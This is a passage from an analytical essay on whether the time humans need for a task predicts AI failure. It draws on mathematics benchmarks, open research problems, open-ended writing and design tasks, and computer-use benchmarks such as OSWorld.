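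Neither calculation nor knowledge of advanced theorems helps much with this problem. Grok 4 failed in all ten of Epoch's trials. In several, it gave the right number, but with a strategy that doesn't work. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch, described more systematic evidence in the interview with Litt. FrontierMath problems have ratings for background (how advanced the required knowledge is), execution (roughly, how long the solution is and how much careful calculation it needs) and creativity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored lower on problems rated high for background and execution, but its scores had no relationship with the creativity rating. Burnham saw the same pattern for GPT-5 and other models.

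The execution rating predicted AI failure, but the creativity rating did not. Execution is close to the time people spend carrying out a solution, while creativity should reflect the time they spend searching for an idea. Human solve time combines the two, so it should predict failure better on problems where most of the time goes into execution. Turbo's problem shows that models could still fail for lack of an idea. But on FrontierMath they may often have known a result that a person would have had to invent, which would explain why the creativity rating didn't predict failure.

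By the summer of 2026, AI was also finding short answers that people had missed for decades. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebraic statement that many mathematicians had believed. Checking an explicit counterexample takes only a short calculation. The decades that mathematicians spent on the conjecture measured how hard the counterexample was for them to find, and an AI system that searches differently may not need a comparable amount of time.

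### Contest problems do show a slope

Despite these examples, problems that are harder for people are usually harder for AI too. METR's mock AIME slope is evidence of this, and Epoch's evaluation of Grok 4 allows another rough estimate. Grok 4 scored 88% on the AIME and two similar contests, but got at most 21% of the points on the 2025 IMO. The AIME allows an average of 12 minutes per question, and the IMO allows 90. If those were the human times, the slope would be about 1.1 per doubling, nearly twice the software average of 0.6.

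Part of that slope comes from a change of format. AIME answers are numbers, while the IMO requires full proofs, which models in 2025 had less practice writing. Litt's objection also applies, because these are time limits, not measured times. All the problems in an olympiad have the same average time allowance, but some are much harder than others. Before Grok 4, publicly available models had solved only the two easiest of the six problems on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts' difficulty ranking predicted those failures, which the time allowance could not have done.

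In 2025, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT that compared people and AI on the same 23 FrontierMath problems. About forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and could use the internet but not generative AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. Together, the teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved.

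Eight problems were solved by at least one team, and all five that o4-mini solved were among them. If the model's successes were unrelated to the teams', the chance of complete overlap would be about 1 in 600. Much of the overlap comes from the easier problems, since about four of the model's five successes were on the eight problems that needed no more than an undergraduate background.

This is good evidence that people and AI found the same problems hard. It is much weaker evidence about time, because difficulty here means how often the teams failed within a fixed time limit. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favorite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Estimating the slope of AI failure against solve time would require human times for all 23 problems.

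### Failures that stick to particular problems

As on software tasks, AI tends to fail at the same mathematics problems repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 attempted 290 problems 32 times each. The table compares the results with those expected if every attempt at every problem had the same 29% chance of success.

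| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Expected with a 29% chance each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 32 | 46% | Over 99.9% |

Extra attempts helped less and less, and Epoch estimated that the share of problems solved would never pass 50%. It then had GPT-5 try ten randomly chosen unsolved problems 100 more times each, and GPT-5 solved none of them. Other models mostly failed on the same problems. Together, all the runs Epoch had collected from several developers' models solved 57% of the problems.

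A model that fails a problem 132 times may still be able to solve it. Epoch gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance of solving it in one attempt is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so the model would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it once.

The models' failures clearly depended more on the problems themselves than on luck. Human time, or something related to it, could explain this, because the models solved more of the problems in the lower tiers, which mathematicians had rated as easier. But some failures came from errors in the benchmark, since a problem with a wrong answer key looks like one that no model can solve, however many times it tries. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026 because of errors. In 2025, it had allowed for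 an error rate of 10%.

FrontierMath's hardest problems are in Tier 4. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of them in a single run in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in 2026. Some of the rise is due to the corrections, but most of it must be real progress. Epoch says that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours and that the hardest ones take several days. Litt's prediction about tests of a few hours' work was therefore right, even though he made it using the measure he distrusts.

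A score of 98% on about forty problems means roughly one failure, so FrontierMath can no longer show whether longer problems are harder for the best models. Researchers who want to test that now have to use unsolved problems.

### Guessing the time for unsolved problems

In early 2026, Epoch AI released 14 research problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and whose proposed solutions a computer program could check. The contributing mathematicians guessed how long the person best able to solve each problem would need, working full time, for a 50% chance of success. This is like a time horizon for a person. The guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, the mathematicians generally warned that their guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise", but Epoch kept them because the range was so wide that it probably contained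 at least some information.

The mathematicians had good reason for caution, because METR's human times come from successful attempts, and every attempt on an open problem has so far failed. The time needed also depends on what other people have discovered. Litt became interested in one problem in 2016 and solved it in 2024, using a result that didn't exist until 2023. He wasn't working on the problem for most of those eight years, and working on it full time in 2016 might not have helped.

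Epoch's pages for two problems that have since been solved still show the original guesses. The table compares them with the range for all 14 problems before any were solved.

| Problem | Guessed human time | Mathematicians who had made a serious attempt | Importance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Ramsey-style problem on hypergraphs | 1–3 months | 5–10 | Moderately interesting | GPT-5.4 Pro solved it in 2026 |
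| The inverse Galois problem for the group M23 | 3–12 months | 5–10 | Major advance | A team using AI solved it by August 2026 |
| All 14 problems at release | 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years | 2–4 to 50–100 | Moderately interesting to breakthrough | Unsolved |

The problem with the shorter guessed solve time was solved first, by an AI model with little human help. We would expect this if solve time were a useful measure of difficulty, but two problems are weak evidence, especially when the high end of each guess is three or four times the low end.

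The hypergraph problem asks for large networks without a certain property, and about ten people in the world knew it well. Will Brian, who contributed it, had wondered whether the approach that GPT-5.4 Pro later took might work, but he was put off because "it seemed hard to work out". Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* describes Epoch's later tests, in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved the problem in two of four attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in one. Slightly older models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, failed every time.

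The problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group M23. The guess of 3–12 months comes from Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois*. Litt had cited the problem as one that people could solve if enough of them worked on it. A team later solved it with AI, and one member said it was "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the team's reasoning and the AI's, according to Epoch AI. A success like this is hard to place on a curve of AI success against human time, because it is partly a human success.

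Failures on open problems are ambiguous too. Epoch AI estimates in *About FrontierMath* that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, for example because the object a problem asks for doesn't exist. The time a human would need doesn't explain an AI system's failure on such a problem. If contributors also tend to guess long solve times for these problems, the data will show failure increasing with estimated time for reasons unrelated to how long humans would take.

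### The Riemann hypothesis and 68 Erdős problems

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is a clear example of a problem that takes people a long time, since it had gone unproved for 167 years after Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859.

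AI does much worse on a list of problems fixed in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them as the most interesting and apparently difficult of the 652 that remained open on his website. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and up to 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

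AI helped to solve the Riemann hypothesis but failed on nearly all of these conjectures, even though few mathematicians would have expected most of them to take longer. This evidence against human time is weaker than it looks, because the two results came from very different procedures. Adamczewski and Bloom counted every attempt. The attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is famous partly because it succeeded, and nobody has published a list of comparable problems on which AI companies spent similar effort and failed. A model also had to solve Bloom's problems alone, whereas Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

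The Riemann hypothesis shows how badly people can misjudge the time left on an unsolved problem. Litt had estimated about a 15% chance that one of the known approaches would work within ten years. In August 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to try to solve it, and Claude failed but improved a related result. Scientific American commented that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved, and Anthropic didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof, but a proof arrived three months later.

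A problem's age is no better at predicting failure. In further attempts, GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture from 1931 that was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. The cheaper of its two successful attempts took 27 hours and cost $405. The model failed on many conjectures that are decades newer.

In these further attempts, failures were again concentrated on particular problems. GPT-6 Astra solved five of the conjectures, succeeding in 14 of its 20 attempts on them. It made 172 attempts on 56 others and never succeeded. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts. If every attempt on every conjecture had the same chance of success, about 7%, the probability of six successes in six attempts on a given conjecture would be less than one in a million. Wrong answer keys, which might explain a similar pattern on FrontierMath, can't explain this one because Lean checks each proof directly.

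Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The 3% score, which one model got in August with a small budget, therefore now understates what AI can do.

### Too little attention, or a lot of computing?

AI might solve decades-old problems because people had hardly worked on them. Litt thinks a shortage of attention holds back nearly every problem in mathematics, because mathematicians specialize so narrowly that sometimes only about ten people understand a given problem. For some constructions, the best known result came from a simple search run on a laptop over a weekend. A problem that has been open for thirty years may have received only three weeks of serious work. If AI then solves it, the achievement may be comparable to a task of a few weeks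 or months. Human working time could still be a good measure of difficulty in such cases, even though the number of years the problem stayed open would be misleading.

This explains many of the early successes. Bloom describes many of the Erdős problems that AI solved as obscure and forgotten, with solutions that only slightly modified well-known techniques. But it doesn't explain the most famous results. In May 2026, OpenAI disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, eighty years after he posed it. A standard reference book had called the underlying problem possibly the best known in its field. In August, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had settled whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a question that numerous mathematicians had tried and failed to answer, according to Quanta Magazine. Both problems had received less attention than the Riemann hypothesis.

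These results also can't all have come from applying known methods at length. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem behind Claude's August result on the primes had needed "a new real idea", and that Claude seemed to have provided one.

The other obvious explanation is computing power, since AI systems can try far more approaches than a person could. In its August work on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude went through 650 unsuccessful ideas, then coordinated about 60 copies of itself, and wrote 31 million tokens in all, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. If enough computing can solve almost any problem, success depends on how much is used, and a time horizon in mathematics means little unless that amount is reported with it.

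The Erdős results only partly support this. GPT-6 Astra's main test cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions. With additional attempts, the total rose to more than $220,000 for five solutions, or about $44,000 each. Spending more did produce more solutions, including two that appeared in only one of three attempts. But most of the successful attempts were cheap. The model disproved one conjecture for $47, and its cheapest solution to each of the five problems cost $617 or less. The rest of the money went on failed attempts. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that difficult problems just need a larger budget, although budgets of millions of dollars might give a different result.

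OpenAI's figures don't settle the question either. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

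A budget can also make problems look hard for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. The model's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary language, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the proof needed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses this example to warn that a model may find a correct argument and still be unable to formalize it for $300. All 66 of GPT-6 Astra's failures in the main test ended because the money ran out. (The researchers had underestimated the model's price, so those attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each.)

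Neither explanation rules out a link between human difficulty and AI failure, and a comparison with slightly easier research problems suggests that there is one. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that uses problems mathematicians have recently solved in their own research, with short, unpublished proofs. In its second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open problems, most of which people had failed to solve for decades. The systems differed and First Proof didn't require Lean, but a gap that large probably reflects the difficulty of the problems as well.

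Better records of failed attempts would make this comparison more precise. If five well-qualified mathematicians each worked on a problem for three months without success, a human would probably need more than a few weeks to solve it, though nobody knows how much more. Burnham told Litt that Epoch was thinking about a measure of difficulty based on how many mathematicians had tried a problem, for how long, and how senior they were. Such records would be hard to reconstruct. Litt suspects nearly everyone thinks a little about the famous problems without announcing it. Citations are a poor substitute, because many papers that cite work on the Riemann hypothesis made no progress towards proving it.

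## How long does open-ended writing, design or analysis take?

An open-ended task, such as a market analysis, has no single right answer and no natural point at which it is finished. An analyst can always check another source or interview another customer, whereas a mathematician is done once the proof is correct. People stop open-ended work when the deadline arrives, the budget runs out, or another hour no longer seems worth it, so the recorded time depends partly on when they choose to stop.

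### One report, several lengths

Suppose a bicycle maker wants to know whether to sell electric bikes in Spain, and a panel of managers rates each analysis from 0 to 100. In this invented case, quality rises with working hours $t$ as follows:

$$Q(t) = 100\,\frac{t}{t+2}$$

| Working time | What the client gets | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | A page of published figures and a rough guess at the size of the market | 33 |
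| 1 day (8 hours) | An estimate from several sources, with competitors' prices | 80 |
| 1 week (40 hours) | The same, plus interviews with shop owners and tests of the main assumptions | 95 |

The task has no definite length until someone sets a standard. Reaching a score of 50 takes 2 hours, 80 takes 8 hours, 90 takes 18 and 95 takes 38.

The analyst often decides how good the work must be, based on what is at stake. Another hour of work adds about two points after 8 hours, half a point after 18, and an eighth of a point after 38. If an hour costs $100, the analyst should stop after 8 hours when each point is worth $50 to the client, after 18 when it is worth $200, and after 38 when it is worth $800. Three equally skilled analysts with the same brief could therefore record completion times of 8, 18 and 38 hours if their clients valued the work differently.

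Now suppose an AI system always produces an analysis worth 85 points. If each analyst's own report sets the pass mark, the AI passes the 8-hour version and fails the other two, so human time looks like an excellent predictor of failure. If the client instead accepts anything above 80, the AI passes all three, and if the client insists on 90, it fails all three. The slope is zero in both cases.

GDPval resembles the first arrangement because its judges compare AI work with an expert's. The MIT survey is closer to the second. It applied one standard to all tasks, which may be one reason its curve was so flat.

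### Chosen time and assigned time

Psychologists have studied a small-scale version of this problem for more than a century. People who answer quickly make more mistakes, so an average response time reflects both how hard the task is and how careful people chose to be. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, recommends setting several deadlines and measuring accuracy at each. In one experiment, people had to identify the middle letter of a row such as HHSHH within limits of 200 to 700 milliseconds. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* describes how accuracy typically changes with more time, starting at the level of guessing, rising steeply and then reaching a ceiling. A market analysis takes tens of thousands of times as long, and its quality may have no ceiling, but the same method would separate its difficulty from the analyst's standards.

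Without a deadline, someone may take a long time because they have high standards or because they got stuck. *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* describes models in which people work until their confidence reaches a goal they set beforehand. Yet in many studies, people who thought for a long time ended up with low confidence. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* discusses one explanation, which is that people lower their standards as time passes.

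The time people choose to spend on professional writing varies widely, as grant proposals show. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed applicants to two British research funders. The median applicant spent 15 days on a proposal, and the middle half spent between 6 and 30 days. In the United States, von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, found that lead investigators spent an average of 116 hours, with a standard deviation of 97. Some of the variation comes from the application format. Applicants to an Australian scheme with short proposals needed seven days on average, according to *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*, while a new proposal to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council took 38 days, according to *Can’t We Do Better?*.

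Spending more time on a proposal didn't seem to improve its chance of funding. Von Hippel and von Hippel found no relation between the two. In the British survey, successful proposals had taken slightly less time than rejected ones, after adjustment for experience and other factors. The times are applicants' recollections, and only 9% of the British applicants responded. Even perfect records wouldn't show whether an extra week improves a proposal, because weaker applicants may need more time to produce the same quality.

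Working time is similarly misleading when AI agents choose it themselves. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compared nine agents on open research problems from 15 papers and found no evidence that longer runs led to better submissions. The slowest agent, which typically worked for 19.5 hours, was among the weakest.

Results look different when researchers set the time limit. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent writing training material for another model scored an average of 0.18 with a 45-minute budget and 0.54 with three hours. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 engineering tasks, including designing an aircraft, sizing concrete buildings and laying out pages. Software scores the results on a continuous scale with no pass mark. All six models tested at several time limits scored higher with more time. On the building and page layout tasks, scores rose by about 9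 points in the second quarter of a full-length run but by only 2 in the last quarter.

A time limit can change an agent's work even when the agent finishes well before it. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for the aircraft task instead of four, it scored 14 points higher, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the four-hour limit, it often stopped after about an hour. The model seems to have used the limit to judge how thorough to be, as a person might.

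### Who decides what is good enough?

A pass mark makes gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. An AI system whose market analyses improve from 60 points to 79 still fails every time if the pass mark is 80. The blog post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests this may explain why models seem to make no progress at designing experiments. Each generation could come closer to acceptable work and still produce nothing a researcher would use.

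Blind preference avoids a fixed pass mark. Judges see two pieces of work without knowing who made them and choose the better one. The standard then depends on how long the other person worked. Suppose a designer makes $n$ logos and submits the best one, while a rival of equal ability submits the best of $m$. If the judges always recognize the best logo, the designer wins with probability

$$P = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

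because each of the $n+m$ logos is equally likely to be the best. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove this for any continuous distribution of quality, as long as the attempts are independent.

If the designer makes one logo an hour and an equally able AI system makes only one in total, the AI wins half the comparisons when the designer works for one hour, 11% when the designer works for eight, and 2% when the designer works for forty. Each doubling of human time halves the AI's odds, even though the brief and the AI's logo stay the same. That is a slope of 0.69 per doubling, slightly steeper than METR's software average. The slope would differ in practice because designers usually build on earlier drafts and real judges make mistakes.

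Experts also disagree about quality. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). These figures imply an acceptance rate of about one in four. Two committees choosing papers at random at that rate would disagree on 37.5% of them, so the real committees did only somewhat better than chance.

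Grant reviewers may be even less consistent. Von Hippel and von Hippel cite a large study that put the reliability of a single reviewer, $r$, at 0.15 to 0.2, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The standard formula for the reliability of the average of $k$ reviewers is

$$R = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 16 to 23 reviewers per proposal. Discussion can increase agreement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers to choose between pairs of AI safety proposals and estimates their agreement at 77%, compared with 50% by chance. This estimate applies after the researchers had discussed their differences, and it includes only judgments in which they felt strong confidence.

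Even when human time is measured accurately, it is uncertain if people disagree about when the work is good enough. If one manager accepts the bicycle analysis at 80 points and another at 90, the same brief is an 8-hour task for the first and an 18-hour task for the second.

### Fixing the time instead of the standard

METR compared experts and AI agents at fixed time budgets in RE-Bench, its 2024 set of machine-learning research problems, because people can keep improving their solutions. When Kwa and colleagues later used the problems to calculate time horizons, they rated each one at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. This gives "eight-hour task" a clear meaning, but roughly half of the people who spend eight hours on one would fail.

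Comparing people and AI at several time budgets also shows which benefits more from extra time. Liu and colleagues used programming contests that last 10 to 14 days, in which contestants keep resubmitting solutions to a problem with no known best answer. The leading contestants kept improving, and each doubling of their time brought a larger gain in rating than the one before. In the one contest where the researchers compared people and agents over the same elapsed time, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 improved quickly and then leveled off, and the ten best people overtook them within days. Whether AI is better than people at this contest therefore depends on the time budget.

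The human curve probably looks better than it should, because it includes only contestants who ranked in the top 10 or top 50. Anyone who had a good first day and then ran out of ideas is likely to be missing. The measured time also includes the hours people spent asleep.

Evaluators must also specify how an agent may use its budget. On a shape-packing problem, Liu and colleagues found that three separate sessions beat one long session with the same total number of tokens, and the difference in ratings implies a win rate of about 82%. Cole and colleagues found the opposite on five engineering tasks, where one full-length run scored almost 6 points more than the better of two half-length runs, as judged by their scores on practice cases.

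The method carries over fairly well to design work that a computer can test, such as an aircraft or a building. Prose is harder because a half-finished report may be only notes, whereas a contest program has a score at every stage. People also plan for their deadline, so the first hour of a week-long analysis isn't the same as a one-hour analysis. Researchers would need different people for each time limit, and judges for every report.

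Researchers could then keep the AI's report fixed and vary how much time people get to write theirs, until blind judges prefer the human report half the time. In the bicycle example, the AI's 85-point analysis would match about 11 hours of human work. The result would still be in hours, but no one would have to decide when the work is finished.

The main obstacle is the amount of human labor required. With 20 briefs, time budgets of one hour, one day and one week, and three people per budget, the writing alone would take 2,940 hours, more than the total for all the human baselines in METR's original study. If the ratio of judging time to working time were the same as for GDPval's experts, three judges per report would add about 2,400 hours.

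### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could produce work that experts would accept, given plenty of time and money. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model relies on. The model had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the papers it wrote as they would conference submissions.

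Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed mainly through poor judgment. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, and when they failed, it argued that no such method could work. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with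 more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, spent its entire $3,000 budget on one of the questions in just over two days. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. Its paper didn't make a new contribution either.

This evidence covers only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less sympathetic to other approaches. One reviewer's rejection would normally be weak evidence, given the disagreement among NeurIPS reviewers. But these reviewers knew the questions unusually well and described basic flaws that anyone can check in the published reviews.

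The result is compatible with human time as a measure of difficulty, since a project that takes researchers months should be hard for AI. But a long chain of steps doesn't explain the failure, because the agents completed all the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that several more weeks wouldn't have helped, because the agents had stopped looking for better ideas. Other evidence suggests that models have trouble judging research. In Baig and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts' preferences only 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5's near-success on METR's test-design task suggests that newer models may do better.

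### The tasks that benchmarks leave out

The essay *benchmarking real work* calls a task "fuzzy" to the extent that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether someone has achieved it. It argues that long projects contain more fuzzy work than short ones, but that test-makers choose long tasks they can grade. Models also tend to do better on tasks where they can check their own progress, and these tasks are easy for developers to use in training. If AI has trouble with fuzzy work, most benchmarks would therefore overstate what it can do, especially on long tasks.

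Suppose an AI system succeeds on 80% of clear one-hour tasks and 50% of clear eight-hour tasks, but on only 40% of fuzzy one-hour tasks and 10% of fuzzy eight-hour tasks. If 10% of real one-hour tasks and 60% of real eight-hour tasks are fuzzy, its success rate on real work falls from 76% at one hour to 26% at eight hours. A benchmark of only clear tasks would show a fall from 80% to 50%. The log-odds of success drop by 0.73 per doubling of task length on the real work and by 0.46 on the benchmark.

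The reasoning is plausible, and models did worse on METR's messier software tasks, but the essay's evidence is mostly anecdotal. Success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall with project length, as it should have if fuzziness made long professional projects much harder for AI.

The essay proposes collecting fuzzy tasks from engineers as they work. Before starting, an engineer saves the state of a project and writes down a rough goal. After the engineer finishes, an AI system turns the goal into full instructions and drafts grading criteria, and an agent attempts the same job. Because the engineer already understands the problem, judging the result should take less than 5% of the time needed to create the task. At 5%, twenty gradings would take as long as the original work, compared with fewer than four at GDPval's ratio.

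Strategy documents and exploratory research may remain too hard to grade even then. The essay suggests including them in larger projects with a clearer overall goal, so that an agent has to set priorities and manage resources. Kirgis and colleagues' research questions are tasks of this kind. Experts took days to review the results, so the study covered only two papers.

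## How much of human time is thinking, and how much is typing, clicking and waiting?

An hour of human work can be mostly typing or mostly thinking. People at work read, recall facts, make decisions, check results, type, operate tools, wait, and learn enough about a job to do it. AI systems do some of these things almost instantly and others badly. Two tasks with the same human completion time can therefore differ a lot in difficulty for AI.

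### Counting keystrokes

The best-known way to divide up routine computer work is the keystroke-level model, which Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published in 1980. It predicts how long an experienced user will need for a task, so that software designers can compare two designs before building either. The designer lists every small action, looks up a standard time for each, and adds the times.

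Suppose an office clerk copies the total of an invoice from an email into a spreadsheet. The clerk decides to start, finds the total, clicks on the spreadsheet, finds the right cell, clicks on it, moves a hand to the keyboard, types "1249.50", checks the number and presses Enter. *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) gives standard times for a typical user, which add up to 10 seconds for this task.

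| Action | Standard time | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a key | 0.28 s | 8 | 2.2 s |
| Point with the mouse | 1.1 s | 2 | 2.2 s |
| Click | 0.2 s | 2 | 0.4 s |
| Move a hand between mouse and keyboard | 0.4 s | 1 | 0.4 s |
| Routine thought | 1.2 s | 4 | 4.8 s |
| Wait for the computer | Varies | 0 | 0 s |

Nearly half of the clerk's time is thinking, but the share depends on experience. Kieras estimates that dragging a file to the trash takes a new user 12.6 seconds and an experienced one 5.9. Both spend 3.5 seconds moving the mouse and pressing its button, but the new user also has to look for the trash can and check the screen after every action.

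The 1.2 seconds covers only routine thoughts, such as remembering a filename. The model would have no standard time for the clerk to work out whether someone had already paid the invoice. When two designs demand different kinds of thinking, Kieras suggests leaving the thinking out and assuming that the user has the answers written on a yellow pad. That is sensible for comparing menus, but working out the answers may be what matters most when judging how hard a task is for AI.

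### Timing the thoughts

Yin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TaskSense*, replaced the single standard thought with eight kinds of mental step: working out what to do next, finding something on the screen, extracting information, recalling, deciding, computing, creating and verifying. They predict the pause before each action from the mental steps that come before it:

$$T = d + \sum_j K_j I_j$$

Here $I_j$ is the size of a mental step. When the step is finding a button, $I_j$ is the logarithm of the number of items on the screen the user has to consider, plus one. $K_j$ is the time this kind of step takes per unit of size, and $d$ is a constant of 0.86 seconds for preparing to move.

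Six people each did 18 office tasks, such as entering interview invitations in a calendar. The researchers timed the pauses between actions, excluding time spent typing or dragging. A language model proposed the mental steps behind each action, and four researchers corrected them without seeing the times. The most demanding computations took about 5.1 seconds. Verifying took 0.8 seconds per unit of size, and finding something took 0.6.

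The mental steps accounted for 46% of the variation in individual pauses and 69% of the variation in their total over a whole task. The number of actions alone accounted for 40% of the variation between tasks. Thinking time is therefore fairly predictable in routine office work, at least once people have corrected the list of steps. With the language model's uncorrected lists, the mental steps accounted for only 28% of the variation in individual pauses and 61% for whole tasks.

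### Two one-hour jobs

Longer tasks divide in the same way. In an invented example, one person spends an hour transcribing a 2,250-word interview, typing at 55 words per minute, and another spends an hour looking for the flaw in a contract.

| Part of the work | Interview | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 41 min | 3 min |
| Operating tools (rewinding, scrolling) | 9 min | 2 min |
| Reading | 0 min | 35 min |
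| Recalling the relevant law | 0 min | 3 min |
| Deciding (what a mumbled word was, whether two clauses conflict) | 5 min | 12 min |
| Checking | 5 min | 5 min |

An AI system can do the typing, the scrolling and most of the reading and recalling with almost no difficulty. These activities take up 50 of the 60 minutes a person spends on the interview and 43 of the 60 spent on the contract, which leaves 10 and 17 minutes of other work. Mistakes in that remaining work matter more for the contract, because a lawyer who misses the flaw has failed at the task, while a transcript with a wrong guess at a mumbled word is still usable.

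### When clicking was the hard part

The mechanical parts of a job can be hard for AI. By Kieras's figures, a person needs about 1.3 seconds to point at a button and click it, but early computer-use agents often clicked in the wrong place. On the desktop benchmark OSWorld, the test's creators traced about 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks, according to METR.

In early 2025, METR estimated that horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. If the software horizon was about 100 minutes, the computer-use horizon would be between 1 and 2.5 minutes. Inaccurate clicking may not fully explain the gap, because horizons were similarly short on WebArena, a website benchmark where agents can read a page's underlying structure instead of a screenshot.

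Clicking is no longer the main obstacle for AI agents. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original test, whose tasks typically take people about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, introduced 108 longer tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and revise it when a new email arrives. Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the longer tasks.

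Going from two minutes to 1.6 hours is 5.6 doublings, so the two scores imply a slope of about 0.53 per doubling, close to METR's software average. Some of the difference must come from content, because the designers chose tasks with difficulties the old test lacked. But success also fell with length within the new test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, at most 10% of those that take around two and a half hours, and none of the longest. The limit of 500 steps per run probably didn't cause this decline for GPT-5.5, which scored about the same overall with 150 or 300 steps.

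*OSWorld 2.0* nevertheless concludes that time horizons carry over only partially to computer use. Among tasks that take people less than half an hour, it rates only 11.1% as easy for agents and 44.4% as hard. This is weak evidence, since those percentages would match a sample of just nine tasks, with one easy and four hard. Among longer tasks, difficulty for AI did rise with human time. Agents now fail mostly by forgetting requirements, overlooking new messages, guessing when they should ask the user, and not checking their work. They spend less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing mistakes.

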